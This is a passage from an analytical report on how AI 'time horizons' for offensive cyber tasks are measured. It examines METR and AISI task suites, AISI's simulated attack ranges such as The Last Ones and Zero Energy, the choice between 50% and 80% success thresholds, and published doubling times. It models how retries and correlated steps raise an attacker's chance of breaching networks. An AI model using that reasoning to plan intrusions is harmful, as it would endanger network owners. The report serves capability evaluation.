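The improvement did not last long. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. When METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in the spring, only five of the 228 tasks took 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, and METR called estimates in that range unstable.

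METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing reporting by The Information, puts the time horizon of recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about one human working week. If that is right, the new tasks made it possible to measure horizons again, at least for software. But timing people on week-long tasks is expensive. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, having three people attempt each of 14 forty-hour tasks would cost $168,000, even if everyone succeeded. The update, by Kinniment and colleagues, has one appendix on estimating difficulty and timing people and another on diagnostics for the time horizon.

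Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty may not keep rising steadily with the logarithm of human time for tasks longer than those METR has tested. If difficulty levels off for very long tasks, horizons will rise quickly without much improvement in the models. If it rises sharply, horizons will seem to stall.

In May, AISI announced that it was developing harder tests, but these were new and improved cyber ranges with active defences, not additional long tasks for the narrow suite.

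### Lower caps and higher thresholds

A lower token cap would make models fail some tasks again. AISI could reduce the cap from 2.5 million tokens to 500,000 without rerunning the models, by using token-censored success rates as it did for larger budgets. Horizons would remain comparable across models if AISI applied the same cap to older ones.

But a lower cap would change what the horizon measures. Under the current cap, there was only one long task that GPT-5.5 did not always solve, and it solved that task every time without the cap. So the cap limited its horizon, rather than any lack of skill. With a cap of 500,000 tokens, many more failures would have this cause, and the horizon would mostly measure how efficiently a model uses tokens.

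Raising the required success rate also helps for a while, because it moves the horizon towards shorter tasks. In the invented example with a failed 8-hour task, the 50% horizon is 61 hours, far outside the range of the data, while the 80% horizon is 8.7 hours, only just outside it. AISI already uses 80%, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 still reached the limit of the suite.

A 95% or 99% horizon would lie even further inside the range but would be hard to measure. METR says a 99% horizon would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and that faulty tasks would affect it much more. At that level, two or three tasks with broken graders could determine the horizon of a model that otherwise never fails.

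### Statistical fixes

When a suite can't determine both the horizon and the slope, researchers can fix the slope in advance. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) did this for benchmarks that publish only an overall score, using 0.6, roughly the average slope in METR's own suite. The last column of the invented example uses the same slope. Changing one 8-hour task from a pass to a fail now lowers the 50% horizon from 61 to 36 hours, which is much more reasonable than a fall from 68,000 to 61. Fewer failures also produce a longer horizon again, as they should.

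Some evidence suggests that this also works on real data. METR compared about a dozen ways of fitting the curve by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. A single slope shared by all models gave the best predictions. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5, and the 80% horizons by a factor of about 2.

For a model like Mythos Preview, though, fixing the slope replaces missing data with an assumption. The invented results with two failures give a 50% horizon of 61 hours at a slope of 0.6 but only 17 hours at a slope of 1.2, and the flatter curve fits them only slightly better. If the model passes every task, fixing the slope still doesn't give a horizon. An ability score that isn't expressed in hours, which Nguyen and Fithian suggest using when a time horizon's meaning is in doubt, wouldn't help either,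 because it also has no upper limit for a model that passes everything.

Another option is a penalised regression, which adds a penalty for extreme values so that the fit always converges. METR used one until March 2026, when it decided the penalty was a mistake. According to METR, the penalty had made every curve slightly too flat, and removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Earlier models' horizons changed less.

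AISI used a penalised regression for its later estimates with larger token budgets, including the 80% horizon of about 14 hours at 50 million tokens. A penalty has the most influence on a fit when the data constrain it weakly, so part of that figure probably comes from the penalty and not from the models' results. It is hard to predict whether the penalty raised or lowered the figure. METR's penalty generally lowered 80% horizons, but AISI's may work differently.

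### Reporting a lower bound

When the data cannot support an upper limit, the most defensible choice is to report only a lower limit. METR nearly does this. According to The Decoder, it gave no precise estimates above 16 hours with the suite it used in May. METR also said the suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best publicly known ones. That is plausible because Mythos Preview had not solved every task in the suite, so a stronger model could still score higher.

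If the long tasks in AISI's suite are representative and their human times are roughly correct, about eight hours would be a reasonable lower bound on Mythos Preview's 50% horizon. The bound on the 80% horizon would have to be lower, because six passes can't establish 80% success at eight hours. AISI could find the 80% bound by looking for the longest range of task lengths that includes at least 14 tasks, all of them solved. If there were a few failures, it would need more tasks.

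A lower bound can't be used as an ordinary point on a trend line, but it can show that a model is above the line. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes in September 2025. If it was on the 4.7-month trend, the trend predicted about 40 minutes for April 2026. Even a two-hour 80% horizon for Mythos Preview would be three times that, so AISI can be fairly confident that the model was above the trend, but it can't tell how far.

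## Simulated network attacks lasting many hours

AISI tests longer attacks on simulated networks called cyber ranges, which look like the long tasks missing from its narrow suite. AISI estimates that the attack in one range, The Last Ones, would take a human expert 14 to 20 hours, longer than any task in the suite. Even the best models often failed it in spring 2026, and a logistic fit requires such failures. The attack also matches METR's idea of a long task, because each step depends on what the earlier ones revealed.

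In May 2026, AISI left the ranges out of its time horizons because it had only two. More ranges would help, but their linked steps and partial progress would still be hard to account for in a time horizon.

### Why ranges are scarce and hard to score

*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains why the institute started building cyber ranges. A typical CTF runs on a handful of machines that can all reach one another, with few false trails and nobody watching for intruders. A company network has internal barriers and several operating systems, and takes a lot of exploring. CTF players would find that exploring boring, but Ghanem thinks it is a likely bottleneck for real attackers and therefore worth testing.

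Ranges take much longer to build than CTFs. Software can generate networks automatically, but it has trouble making them coherent, for example by putting a document in one place that contains a clue about another. The people with the skills to build good ranges are mostly busy defending real networks, according to Ghanem, and most existing ranges suit human trainees or older kinds of AI.

An expert might spend hours on dull exploration, reading files that a model reads in minutes. Those hours add to the human time without making the range much harder for the model, so a range that takes an expert 20 hours may be easier for AI than a 20-hour puzzle.

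Scoring is also difficult because AISI counts the steps completed, to show how far an attacker got, while METR's formula needs a pass or fail for each task. If AISI counted only complete solves, every model before April 2026 would score zero on The Last Ones. If it treated the 32 steps as separate tasks, they would average 26 to 38 minutes, and the range would no longer provide a long task.

Splitting the range also leaves gaps in the data. A run that gets stuck at step 10 may never attempt step 20. Counting the later steps as failures makes the model look too weak, because it might have completed some of them if it had started there. Leaving them out makes it look too strong, because the runs that get that far are mostly the ones that are going well.

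AISI runs its ranges with up to 100 million tokens. Most models would probably run out long before finishing under the 2.5-million-token cap that AISI uses for its main horizon estimates, because by AISI's formula a 20-hour task needs 8 to 20 times as many tokens as a one-hour task.

### The Last Ones

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small company network. The Decoder describes the network as about 20 machines in four sections, with a protected database as the final target. The model starts with access to the network but no login details. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps, which McFadyen and colleagues group into nine milestones. There are no active defenders, and setting off a security alert carries no penalty.

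AISI published its first results in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. In April 2026, AISI added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the attack.

| Model | Token budget | Average steps completed, of 32 | Complete solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | none |
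| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |

In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had solved the range in 6 of 10 attempts and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved it in 3 of 10. The Decoder had earlier reported 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a difference between versions precisely. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would do at least this much better about 18% of the time. The newer version also solved a second range that the older version could not, which makes a real improvement more likely.

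For the seven models in the first comparison, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps completed by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of steps. AISI had found a similar pattern in success rates on other cyber tasks. Anyone who can pay for the tokens can get this improvement without any particular skill.

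Adding tokens soon becomes an inefficient way to get further through the attack, though. Opus 4.6 gained about six steps from the tenfold increase, or just under two per doubling. At that rate, it would need between eight and nine more doublings to complete the other 16 steps, or nearly 40 billion tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview, a more capable model, completed the whole attack within 100 million tokens.

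### Steps are not equal amounts of work

The best single run in the first comparison completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack (43%). The completed steps would take an expert about 16 minutes each on average, and the remaining ten about 48 minutes each. Counting steps therefore overstates progress through the attack.

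At 10 million tokens, the average rose from 1.7 to 9.8 steps in 18 months, a doubling every seven months. This is not a doubling time for the horizon, because later steps take longer and the count cannot go above 32.

Averages also hide differences between runs. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, three of which completed all 32. The other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's 16, so most of Mythos Preview's lead came from the three complete solves.

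### Fourteen hours or twenty

AISI's first paper estimated that a human would need 14 hours to complete The Last Ones. By April, AISI was giving a figure of 20 hours, without explaining the change. Both accounts describe a 32-step attack, and the April chart shows old and new models together, so AISI more likely revised its estimate than rebuilt the range. It might have consulted more experts or timed someone on part of the attack, but this is speculation.

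The change matters because horizons are measured in human time. If the only evidence about a model is that it solves the range half the time, its 50% horizon equals the time a human needs to complete the range. Raising that time from 14 to 20 hours lengthens the horizon by about half a doubling, or 2.4 months of progress at AISI's 4.7-month doubling time, even though the model has not changed.

For other success rates, the horizon also depends on the slope. The table uses METR's typical slope of 0.6.

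| Complete solves | 50% horizon if the range takes 14 hours | 50% horizon if it takes 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 5.3 hours | 7.5 hours |
| 6 of 10 | 22 hours | 32 hours |

The small number of attempts creates more uncertainty than the estimate of human time. Six solves in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 26 to 88%, so even if the 20-hour human time and the slope were exactly right, the horizon could be between 6 and nearly 200 hours.

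When the range is one task among many, a longer human time can lower the horizon. The invented model from the previous section failed two of 36 tasks and had a fitted 50% horizon of 68,000 hours. If it also fails a range that takes a person 14 hours, its horizon falls to about 54 hours. If the range takes 20 hours, the horizon falls to about 46 hours, because a failure on a longer task makes the fitted curve steeper. If the model had solved the range, the longer time would have raised its horizon. Changing 14 hours to 20 would therefore widen the gap in horizon between models that solve the range and similar models that fail it.

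### Cooling Tower

AISI's second range simulates an attack on an industrial control system in seven steps. The newest models in the first comparison averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run completed more than three. The first version of Mythos Preview also failed to complete the range. AISI found that it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure provides little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

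The same model had now completed both ranges, which were small networks without defenders. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that cyber tests need active defenders, citing AISI's results as a sign that models may soon master ranges made of passive, vulnerable systems.

### Zero Energy

AISI's next published range, Zero Energy, was much harder. It simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research, and the model has to gain administrative control of the research systems. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted route for the attacker to find, and its designers followed many standard defensive practices. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

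AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken in without human help.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time per solve | Median cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | all 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the range took five months to design, build and secure. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to last much longer. The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

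The conditions favoured the models in several ways. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could get the models to do. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security team and no person or AI responding to the attack (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). AISI had turned off one Windows security feature that worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.

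AISI also made a mistake in setting up the network, which let the models reach protected internal systems directly instead of first having to break into machines on the outside. The models still had to defeat the internal defences, but the attack was shorter than AISI had intended. Any human completion time would have to be for this shorter attack.

Zero Energy lacks the cloud services, staff and years of accumulated clutter that most real companies have, which could make a real network either harder or easier to attack. Zorz reports that AISI thinks the models could do better with better software around them, a larger budget or a human guide.

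### Hours that are not a horizon

GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours is how long the model ran, not a time horizon. The abstract of AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), gives no figure for how long a human would take.

The model's hours also can't be converted into human hours, because the result would depend on which model ran the attack. If agents are several times faster than people, as METR says, the human time would be several days. But GPT-6 Astra took nearly three times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra on the same network, so converting its time the same way would give a human estimate nearly three times longer.

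Estimating the human time is also harder when the designers haven't built in a route. For The Last Ones, experts can consider the 32 known steps one by one. For Zero Energy, they would have to guess how long a person would take to discover a way in, including dead ends. Once the models have found a route, experts could estimate how long it takes to follow, but following a known route is much easier than discovering one. The alternative is to pay several skilled people to try, perhaps for days or weeks, and some may fail.

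Counting the number of solves avoids this problem and is enough for some decisions. Constantin reports that, in AISI's view, the results support OpenAI's assessment that both models have reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. Such an assessment depends on what the models can do rather than how long a person would take to do the same work.

The number of solves can't distinguish between models that succeed every time. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every recorded run, although one needed much more time and money. Even 12 solves in 12 runs are compatible, at 95% one-sided confidence, with a true success rate as low as 78% on this one range. GPT-6 Astra's record also excludes any unfinished runs, so it would overstate the model's success rate if those runs stopped because the model was struggling.

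The two models still differ in cost, which matters to an attacker. At an assumed $100 an hour, $168 would buy less than two hours of a professional's time. Costs also vary a lot between runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest solve, which took 5 hours 18 minutes, cost about $50. However, a developer can halve the cost by halving its prices, without making the model more capable. Cost per solve also can't be calculated for GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded.

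The cost of a run also depends on the state of the network when it starts. RAND observed one AI model saving time and money by building on what a different model had already done to the target, so costs are comparable only if every run starts from a clean copy of the network.

### What one range can add

A range with a reliable human completion time could improve a horizon estimate by supplying failures on long tasks. But it would still be only one task, and with a correlation of 0.8 between runs, ten attempts at it give about as much information as 1.2 independent results.

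The Last Ones is most useful for now as a check on horizons estimated from shorter tasks. AISI estimated in mid-2026 that the best models would solve a typical 14-hour task 80% of the time with 50 million tokens. With 100 million tokens, the newer Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If the true success rate were 80%, six or fewer solves would happen about 12% of the time, so Mythos Preview's result could easily be bad luck, but three or fewer would be very unlikely. GPT-5.5 may have had a shorter horizon than the best model. Using 20 hours instead of 14 as the human time would reduce the expected success rate to about 75%, which explains only a little of the shortfall.

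In July, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 also did worse on this range than its results on short tasks suggested. Together, these results suggest that a linked attack is harder for models than a self-contained task that takes people equally long. They could also mean that The Last Ones is unusually hard for its length. Distinguishing between these explanations would require several ranges of similar length, with people timed on each.

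AISI has built more ranges since May, so having only two may no longer be the main obstacle. At the same assumed rate, having three professionals attempt a 20-hour range would cost about $6,000, which is little compared with five months of building one. But even with a human time, Zero Energy could not have given a precise horizon for any of the three models, because each solved it in either all of its completed runs or none. It could only have shown that the horizons of the two Astra models were probably longer than the human time and that GPT-5.6 Sol's was probably shorter.

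## Choosing between 50 and 80 percent success

Palisade, Peters and Lyptus reported cyber horizons at 50% success, while AISI's 2026 estimates are at 80%. A model's 80% horizon is usually several times shorter than its 50% horizon, so comparing the two kinds of estimate requires a conversion. Which threshold is more useful depends partly on whether the attacker can retry until something works or gets only one chance.

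### Converting one horizon into the other

In the logistic formula, predicted success is the sigmoid of slope × (log2 horizon − log2 task time). The sigmoid equals 0.8 when its input is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.386. At the 80% horizon, therefore,

slope × (log2 50% horizon − log2 80% horizon) = 1.386

which rearranges to

80% horizon = 50% horizon / 2^(1.386 / slope)

If a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and the slope is 0.6, the formula divides the horizon by about 5, giving an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes. With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon is about 23 minutes.

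METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) writes the same conversion as the 50% horizon times (1/4)^(1/slope), with the slope in natural logarithms. A slope of 0.6 per doubling is 0.87 in those units, and entering 0.6 gives 6 minutes instead of 12.

The conversion lets us compare Lyptus with AISI. If the slope is 0.6, the 50% horizon of 3.1 hours that Clark quotes for GPT-5.3 Codex becomes about 37 minutes at 80%. AISI's trend line stood at about 33 minutes in February 2026, when that model came out, assuming that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was on the line. The two figures are surprisingly close, given that the teams used different tasks and human times, but the agreement depends on the assumed slope. A slope of 0.4 would give 17 minutes, and a slope of 1 would give 71.

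### Ord's half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler relationship that needs no slope. It assumes that a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Radioactive atoms decay in this way, so the 50% horizon acts as a half-life:

success rate = 0.5^(task time / 50% horizon)

Under this model, the 80% horizon is always ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 times the 50% horizon, or 19 minutes for a 50% horizon of an hour. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many steps, and failing any one of them fails the task. This would also explain why an AI model that can do a day's work half the time would complete two days' work only a quarter of the time, since it would have to succeed on both days.

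Ord drew these curves over METR's results for six models and judged that they fitted about as well as the logistic curves, using one parameter instead of two, but did not test this formally. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes, about a quarter of its 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord's curves predict about a third, and Ord considered the difference within the margin of error. However, Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, compared with the 3.1 times that Ord's curves predict. The penalised regression that METR used at the time lowered 80% horizons, so it may account for part of the difference.

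Hamilton (2026) then refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change during a task:

success rate = 0.5^((task time / 50% horizon)^k)

A k of 1 gives Ord's constant failure rate, while a k below 1 means the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. These results convinced Ord to give up the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. With a falling rate, AI models do worse on short tasks than Ord's half-life model predicts, and better on long ones.

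This doesn't necessarily mean that models become more dependable as they work. Ord pointed out in 2025 that averaging over easy and hard tasks makes the failure rate appear to fall, even if it is constant within each task. GPT-5's results fit that explanation, since it passed some tasks near its horizon every time and failed others every time.

The table gives the horizons that each curve implies for a model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes.

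| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, slope 0.6 | 12 minutes | 18 seconds |
| Logistic, slope 1 | 23 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Constant failure rate | 19 minutes | 52 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 9 minutes | 3 seconds |

METR's data aren't enough to tell which curve is right. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic curve fitted better for another seven. The two curves gave similar horizons for success rates between 20 and 80%, but very different ones at 99% and above. So 80% is about the highest success rate at which the data can support a horizon estimate that doesn't depend largely on the choice of curve.

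### When the doubling times match

In logarithms, the conversion formula is

log2 80% horizon = log2 50% horizon − 1.386 / slope

If every AI model has the same slope, the last term is constant, so the 50 and 80 percent trends are parallel lines on a logarithmic chart and have the same doubling time. In Ord's model, the two doubling times always match.

If newer models have flatter curves, the 80% horizon grows more slowly than the 50% horizon. Suppose the 50% horizon doubles every five months, or four times in 20 months, while the slope falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The 80% horizon then doubles only about three times, or once every 6.8 months. If the slope rose from 0.5 to 0.8 instead, the 80% horizon would double every four months.

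Doubling times at 50% and 80% success have usually been close so far. METR's original estimates, as Ord reports them, were 212 days at 50% and 213 days at 80%. The revised paper by Kwa and colleagues gives 207 and 204 days. AISI found eight months at both thresholds in November 2025. *BRIDGE* (2026), which infers task lengths from models' results instead of timing people on every task, gives about six months at 50% and six to seven at 80%.

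The matching doubling times mainly show that the slope of the fitted logistic curve has stayed stable. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) explains that the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, because the curve has only two parameters and can't fit its top and bottom separately. A model that improves on long tasks can even get a shorter 80% horizon. METR recommends a more flexible curve for anyone with a large enough benchmark.

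Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of around 4 hours 49 minutes on software tasks but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to a METR statement quoted in the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an 80% horizon of 32 minutes, although its 50% horizon was 2 hours 53 minutes, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Opus 4.5's horizon was therefore 67% longer at 50% success but slightly shorter at 80%. The implied slopes are about 0.41 for Opus 4.5 and 0.57 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

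METR attributed the gap between Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons to the model doing comparatively well on longer tasks. A commenter on the post counted successes on about a quarter of the two-to-four-hour tasks but about half of the four-to-16-hour tasks. A logistic curve that falls with task length can't reproduce that pattern, so the fitted curve flattens. METR's penalised regression also flattened the curves, but correcting the regression did not remove the gap. METR's corrected horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 are about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about ten.

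Flatter curves may partly reflect a benchmark running out of difficult tasks. In 2025, METR found that weak and strong models had similar slopes on its own suite. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, the best models did hardly any worse on questions that take people longer. If the same happens on a cyber suite, its 80% trend could fall behind its 50% trend even though the models are not becoming less dependable. Some of the differences between models' slopes are probably noise, since METR predicted held-out results best with a single slope for all models. A shared slope would make the 50% and 80% doubling times identical by construction.

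### The case for each threshold

A 50% horizon is usually easier to estimate than an 80% horizon, and according to Ord, METR chose it for that reason. A run is most informative when its outcome is hardest to predict. In a logistic fit, the information one run provides about the horizon is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of success. This is 0.25 at 50% success, 0.16 at 80% and 0.01 at 99%. The 50% estimate also depends little on the slope if the suite has plenty of tasks on both sides of that horizon.

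Peters argues that the measure is easy to explain to policymakers, who understand what it means for a model to complete a six-minute offensive task half the time. A low success threshold may also be enough to identify a danger. Kwa and colleagues could not rule out that a model with a one-month horizon would be capable of catastrophic harm, even at 50% reliability.

But a 50% horizon can still depend on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original data had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range where the leading models' horizons fell in 2025. A 50% horizon also reaches the length of a suite's longest task sooner than an 80% horizon does. With a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon gets there 2.3 doublings later, or about 11 months at AISI's 4.7-month doubling time.

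The other argument for 80% is that it is closer to the reliability people want when they hand over a task, though METR says some work needs a success rate of at least 98% to be worth automating.

The main weakness of an 80% horizon is its sensitivity to faulty tasks. If 5% of the tasks at every length are broken and impossible to pass, the observed success rate of the model with a 60-minute horizon and a slope of 0.6 falls to 50% at 53 minutes instead of 60, and to 80% at 8.7 minutes instead of 12. This cuts the 50% horizon by 12% and the 80% horizon by 28%. Faulty tasks are common enough to matter. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and updated another 53 because descriptions were confusing, scoring was wrong or easy to exploit, or human times needed correcting.

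Errors in human completion times have a similar effect. If an expert estimates that a two-hour task takes ten minutes, a model that fails it seems to have failed an easy task. METR estimates that correcting for such errors might raise its 80% horizons by about 20%, though it could not rule out any increase from zero to 50%. AISI's 80% horizons may also be too short, because up to two thirds of its human times are expert estimates.

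If 5% of tasks were broken, the 99% horizon would be zero for every model, because no task length would have an observed success rate that high. METR says measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them.

### When an attacker can try again

If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

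1 − (1 − p)^n

A model with a 50% chance of success on each try will succeed at least once in five tries 97% of the time. Retrying also lets a model complete longer tasks. It needs only a 13% chance per try to have a 50% chance of at least one success in five. With a slope of 0.6, a model with a one-hour horizon has a 13% chance per try on tasks of about nine hours.

A low threshold makes more sense when a failed attempt does the attacker little harm and success is easy to check. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists needing only one success among attackers' advantages, along with choosing their targets. According to Peters, the attackers in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 used Claude against roughly 30 targets. If each attack had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 30 attacks would be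 about 96%.

People who attack networks for a living may also fail more often than they succeed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models a ten-person group attacking small and medium-sized companies. It assumes that half the attacks fail after about a day's effort, a quarter fail after five days, and the remaining quarter take ten days and may succeed. An attempt takes 4.25 days on average, and the group can make about 150 a year. These figures are assumed rather than measured, but under them a business could run on a success rate of 25% or less.

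A high threshold could therefore delay a warning. The security company Irregular tested leading models on tasks that require chaining several vulnerabilities together, the hardest tier of its tests. Their success rate rose from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60% by late autumn, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. That is high enough to pass a 50% threshold but not an 80% one.

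### When every step has to work

An intrusion can also require several steps in a row. If a model gets one try at each of five steps, succeeds at each 80% of the time, and the outcomes are independent, it completes all five only about 33% of the time (0.8^5). To complete all five 80% of the time, it would need to succeed at each step about 96% of the time.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) found this kind of decline in competitions where AI agents attacked and defended systems. The attackers' success rates had 95% confidence intervals of 17 to 43% for getting into a machine, 6 to 26% for capturing an ordinary user's flag, and 0.4 to 11% for capturing the flag that requires full control. Limited time was one reason, because gaining higher privileges often took several rounds of searching and exploiting.

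Retries can make up for unreliable steps if failure has no consequences. With six independent tries at 50%, a model gets past a step 98.4% of the time, and past 32 such steps 60% of the time. A model could therefore complete a long attack fairly often without being reliable on any single try. The newer Claude Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones, the 32-step range where alerts carry no penalty, in six of ten attempts, though the match with the calculated 60% is a coincidence.

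A defender who notices failures changes this. Suppose that each failed try has a 10% chance of raising an alarm that ends the attack, and that the attacker otherwise tries again. The chance of getting past one step is then

p / (p + (1 − p) × 0.1)

| Success per try | Five steps, one try each | Five steps, retrying until caught | 32 steps, retrying until caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 62% | 5% |
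| 80% | 33% | 88% | 45% |

On the long attack, the more reliable model is about nine times as likely to succeed. An 80% horizon is therefore more relevant to attacks on a defended network, although AISI has measured its horizons only on tasks without defenders. RAND adds that tests of offence alone leave out how AI may be helping defenders.

### Why tries are not independent

The 97% figure assumes that each attempt at a task has an independent 50% chance of success, which METR's GPT-5 results contradict. If a model always passes a third of the tasks near its horizon, always fails another third and has a 50% chance per try on the rest, five tries at each task would solve only 66% of them. Even unlimited tries would solve only two thirds, because the model lacks something that the remaining tasks require.

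Correlation between linked steps makes it more likely that all of them succeed. If five steps depend on the same skill, a model that can do one can probably do the others. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, all five succeed 33% of the time when the steps are independent, and 80% of the time when they always succeed or fail together.

The logistic curve implies some correlation of this kind, or some ability to recover from mistakes. At a slope of 0.6, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of 12-minute tasks and 50% of one-hour tasks. If an hour-long task were five independent 12-minute tasks, the model would complete all five only 33% of the time.

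Attackers can make their attempts less correlated by changing the model, its instructions or the target. Five attacks on companies with different software are closer to independent attempts than five attacks on the same company are. But if all five companies use the same product, a model that can't break into one may fail against the others for the same reason.

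## Why the published doubling times differ, and how they have held up

Published doubling times for offensive cyber work run from 4.7 to 9.8 months. The starting year of each trend and the human completion times assigned to the tasks account for much more of that spread than the choice between 50 and 80 percent success. That choice makes little difference because horizons at the two success rates have usually grown at about the same pace.

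The table compares the cyber estimates with a software trend that AISI calculated from METR's results. Growth per year is 2^(12 / doubling time in months). The table omits Palisade's one-hour horizon because Palisade gave no doubling time.

| Study | Period | Success rate | Budget per attempt | Human times | Longest task | Horizon | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
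| Peters, July 2025 | 2019 to mid-2025 | 50% | 15 or 25 tool calls on CTFs | Mostly estimates, some first blood times | 25 hours | 6 minutes, June 2025 | about 5 months | 5.3-fold |
| Lyptus, long trend | 2019 to early 2026 | 50% | 2 million tokens | Professionals' times and estimates | 6.8 hours | 3.1 to 3.2 hours, February 2026 | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Lyptus, recent trend | 2024 to early 2026 | 50% | 2 million tokens | As above | 6.8 hours | As above | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
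| AISI, November 2025 | Early 2023 to 2025 | 50% and 80% | Not stated | Experts' estimates | Not stated | Over an hour at 50%, mid-2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | Late 2024 to early 2026 | 80% | 2.5 million tokens | Over a third timed, the rest estimated | 12 hours | 16 minutes, September 2025 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| METR's software tasks, calculated by AISI | Late 2024 to spring 2026 | 80% | Not stated | METR's times and estimates | Over 16 hours | About 70 minutes, February 2026 | 4.2 months, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview | 7.2-fold, or 8-fold |

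The horizon grows 5.5-fold in two years if it doubles every 9.8 months, and 34-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months.

### The starting year

METR's software results are the cleanest test of how the starting year affects the doubling time, because the tasks and human times stay the same and only the range of models changes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of AI research, quotes a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025 (95% interval 162 to 223 days) and 131 days since 2023 (107 to 161 days). The two intervals do not quite overlap.

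Lyptus's data show the same pattern more strongly. The horizon rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 to 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex, or 8.5 doublings. At one doubling every 5.7 months, a little over four of those came after the start of 2024. That leaves about four for the four years before, or roughly one a year. A later starting date probably explains much of the fall in AISI's estimate too.

Both starting years are defensible. The economic model uses the 131-day figure because it covers the period in which people have used AI systems for research, and there is a similar reason to use recent data when forecasting next year's hacking ability. But a short window contains few models, and one burst of progress can fill most of it.

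Different start dates may also explain much of the remaining gap between Lyptus's 5.7 months and AISI's 4.7. Lyptus's recent trend starts in January 2024, and AISI's starts that September, with the first reasoning models. If progress sped up when those models arrived, as AISI thinks, Lyptus's trend includes some of the slower months before them. A one-month gap is also small given how few models each trend includes.

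Peters is the exception. His trend starts with GPT-2, like Lyptus's long one, but his doubling time is about half as long.

### Errors in the human times

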